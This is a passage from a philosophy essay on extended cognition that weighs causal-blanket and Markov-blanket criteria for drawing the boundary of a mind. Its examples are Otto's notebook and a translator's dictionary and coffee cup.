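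In this construction the active variable summarises Otto's side and the sensory variable summarises the other side. The method does not require a steady state, and it can handle systems whose next step depends on the distant past. It also connects the past with the future instead of variables at a single moment, which matters for memory. With *M* for internal and *E* for external states, Rosas and colleagues point out that a current-state blanket implies

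$$I(M_t; E_t) \leq I(M_t; A_t, S_t)$$

The case of Otto at the window exceeds this limit, because the left side is at least 0.075 bits and the right side is zero. A causal blanket has no such limit, so it allows old memories of this kind.

Rosas and colleagues prove that every division into two processes has a causal blanket, which is unique apart from relabelling. So Otto alone has one, and so does Otto with his notebook. The analyst still has to choose the division first, which was Facchin's complaint about Markov blankets.

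Causal blankets do offer a way to compare divisions. The next states of the two sides may be correlated even given the whole past of both, and no causal blanket can account for this remaining correlation. A large remainder suggests that a loop of perception and action is a poor description of the system. In the notebook example, the remainder between Otto's memory and the page is zero because the pen skips and the memory fades independently, so it gives no reason to move the page to the other side. The remainder also depends on how often the analyst takes measurements. If she checked only once a day, Otto could learn something and write it down between two checks, and his memory and the page would seem to change together. That would count against a boundary between them, but checking often enough to separate the two events would remove this evidence.

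### A translator's coffee cup

Since each test fails in some cases, one might combine several. Carl, Mizowaki and colleagues (2025), in *From Representation to Enactment*, do this for a translator at her desk, surrounded by a source text, a keyboard, a dictionary, a terminology database and a cup of coffee. They want to include some of these in the translating mind without including everything she touches. They propose four criteria:

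1. Trust and glue: she relies on the resource and organises her work around having it, rather than consulting it now and then.
2. Dependence: removing the resource would reorganise the activity, and not just deprive her of one optional source of information.
3. Dynamical integration: she and the resource keep shaping each other's role in the activity.
4. Markov blanket: inside and outside are conditionally independent given the blanket.

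Carl and colleagues exclude the cup because it offers the translator no relevant affordance, or possibility for action, that helps organise the translation. This is surely right, but the exclusion comes before the four criteria and doesn't depend on them. The blanket criterion contributes least, since they write that a blanket doesn't by itself determine which resources are constituents.

They say that the criteria together provide a principled basis for moving the boundary, but they don't explain what to do when the criteria disagree. They suggest, for example, that when a translator gets stuck and looks something up, the dictionary may become part of the translating system until she closes it. But the glue criterion excludes things like a dictionary opened for one problem, so the dictionary doesn't count if a resource has to meet all four criteria. If meeting one is enough, the cup of a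 translator who can't work without coffee also counts, because it passes the test of dependence.

It is also unclear when the blanket moves. In one passage, Carl and colleagues describe it as shifting in real time with the translator's attention, expanding when she has a problem to solve and tightening when the work goes smoothly. In another, they warn against treating it as tracking moment-to-moment changes in attention. An experimenter who took away the dictionary halfway through a text could measure how the translator's gaze and typing changed, but wouldn't know which of these two boundaries to compare the result with.

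Combining criteria can be principled if we know which errors each one makes, as doctors often do when they combine tests. Closure and the writing test complement each other in this way. The writing test excludes the street sign that closure lets in, and experiments on both halves of the loop exclude the photocopy. But the combination still doesn't exclude the cup, because the amount of coffee left depends on how much the translator has drunk, and she looks into the cup to find out. To exclude it, we have to specify that the activity is translating and that the coffee level has no bearing on it. If the activity is pacing herself through a long afternoon, the cup is a useful record.
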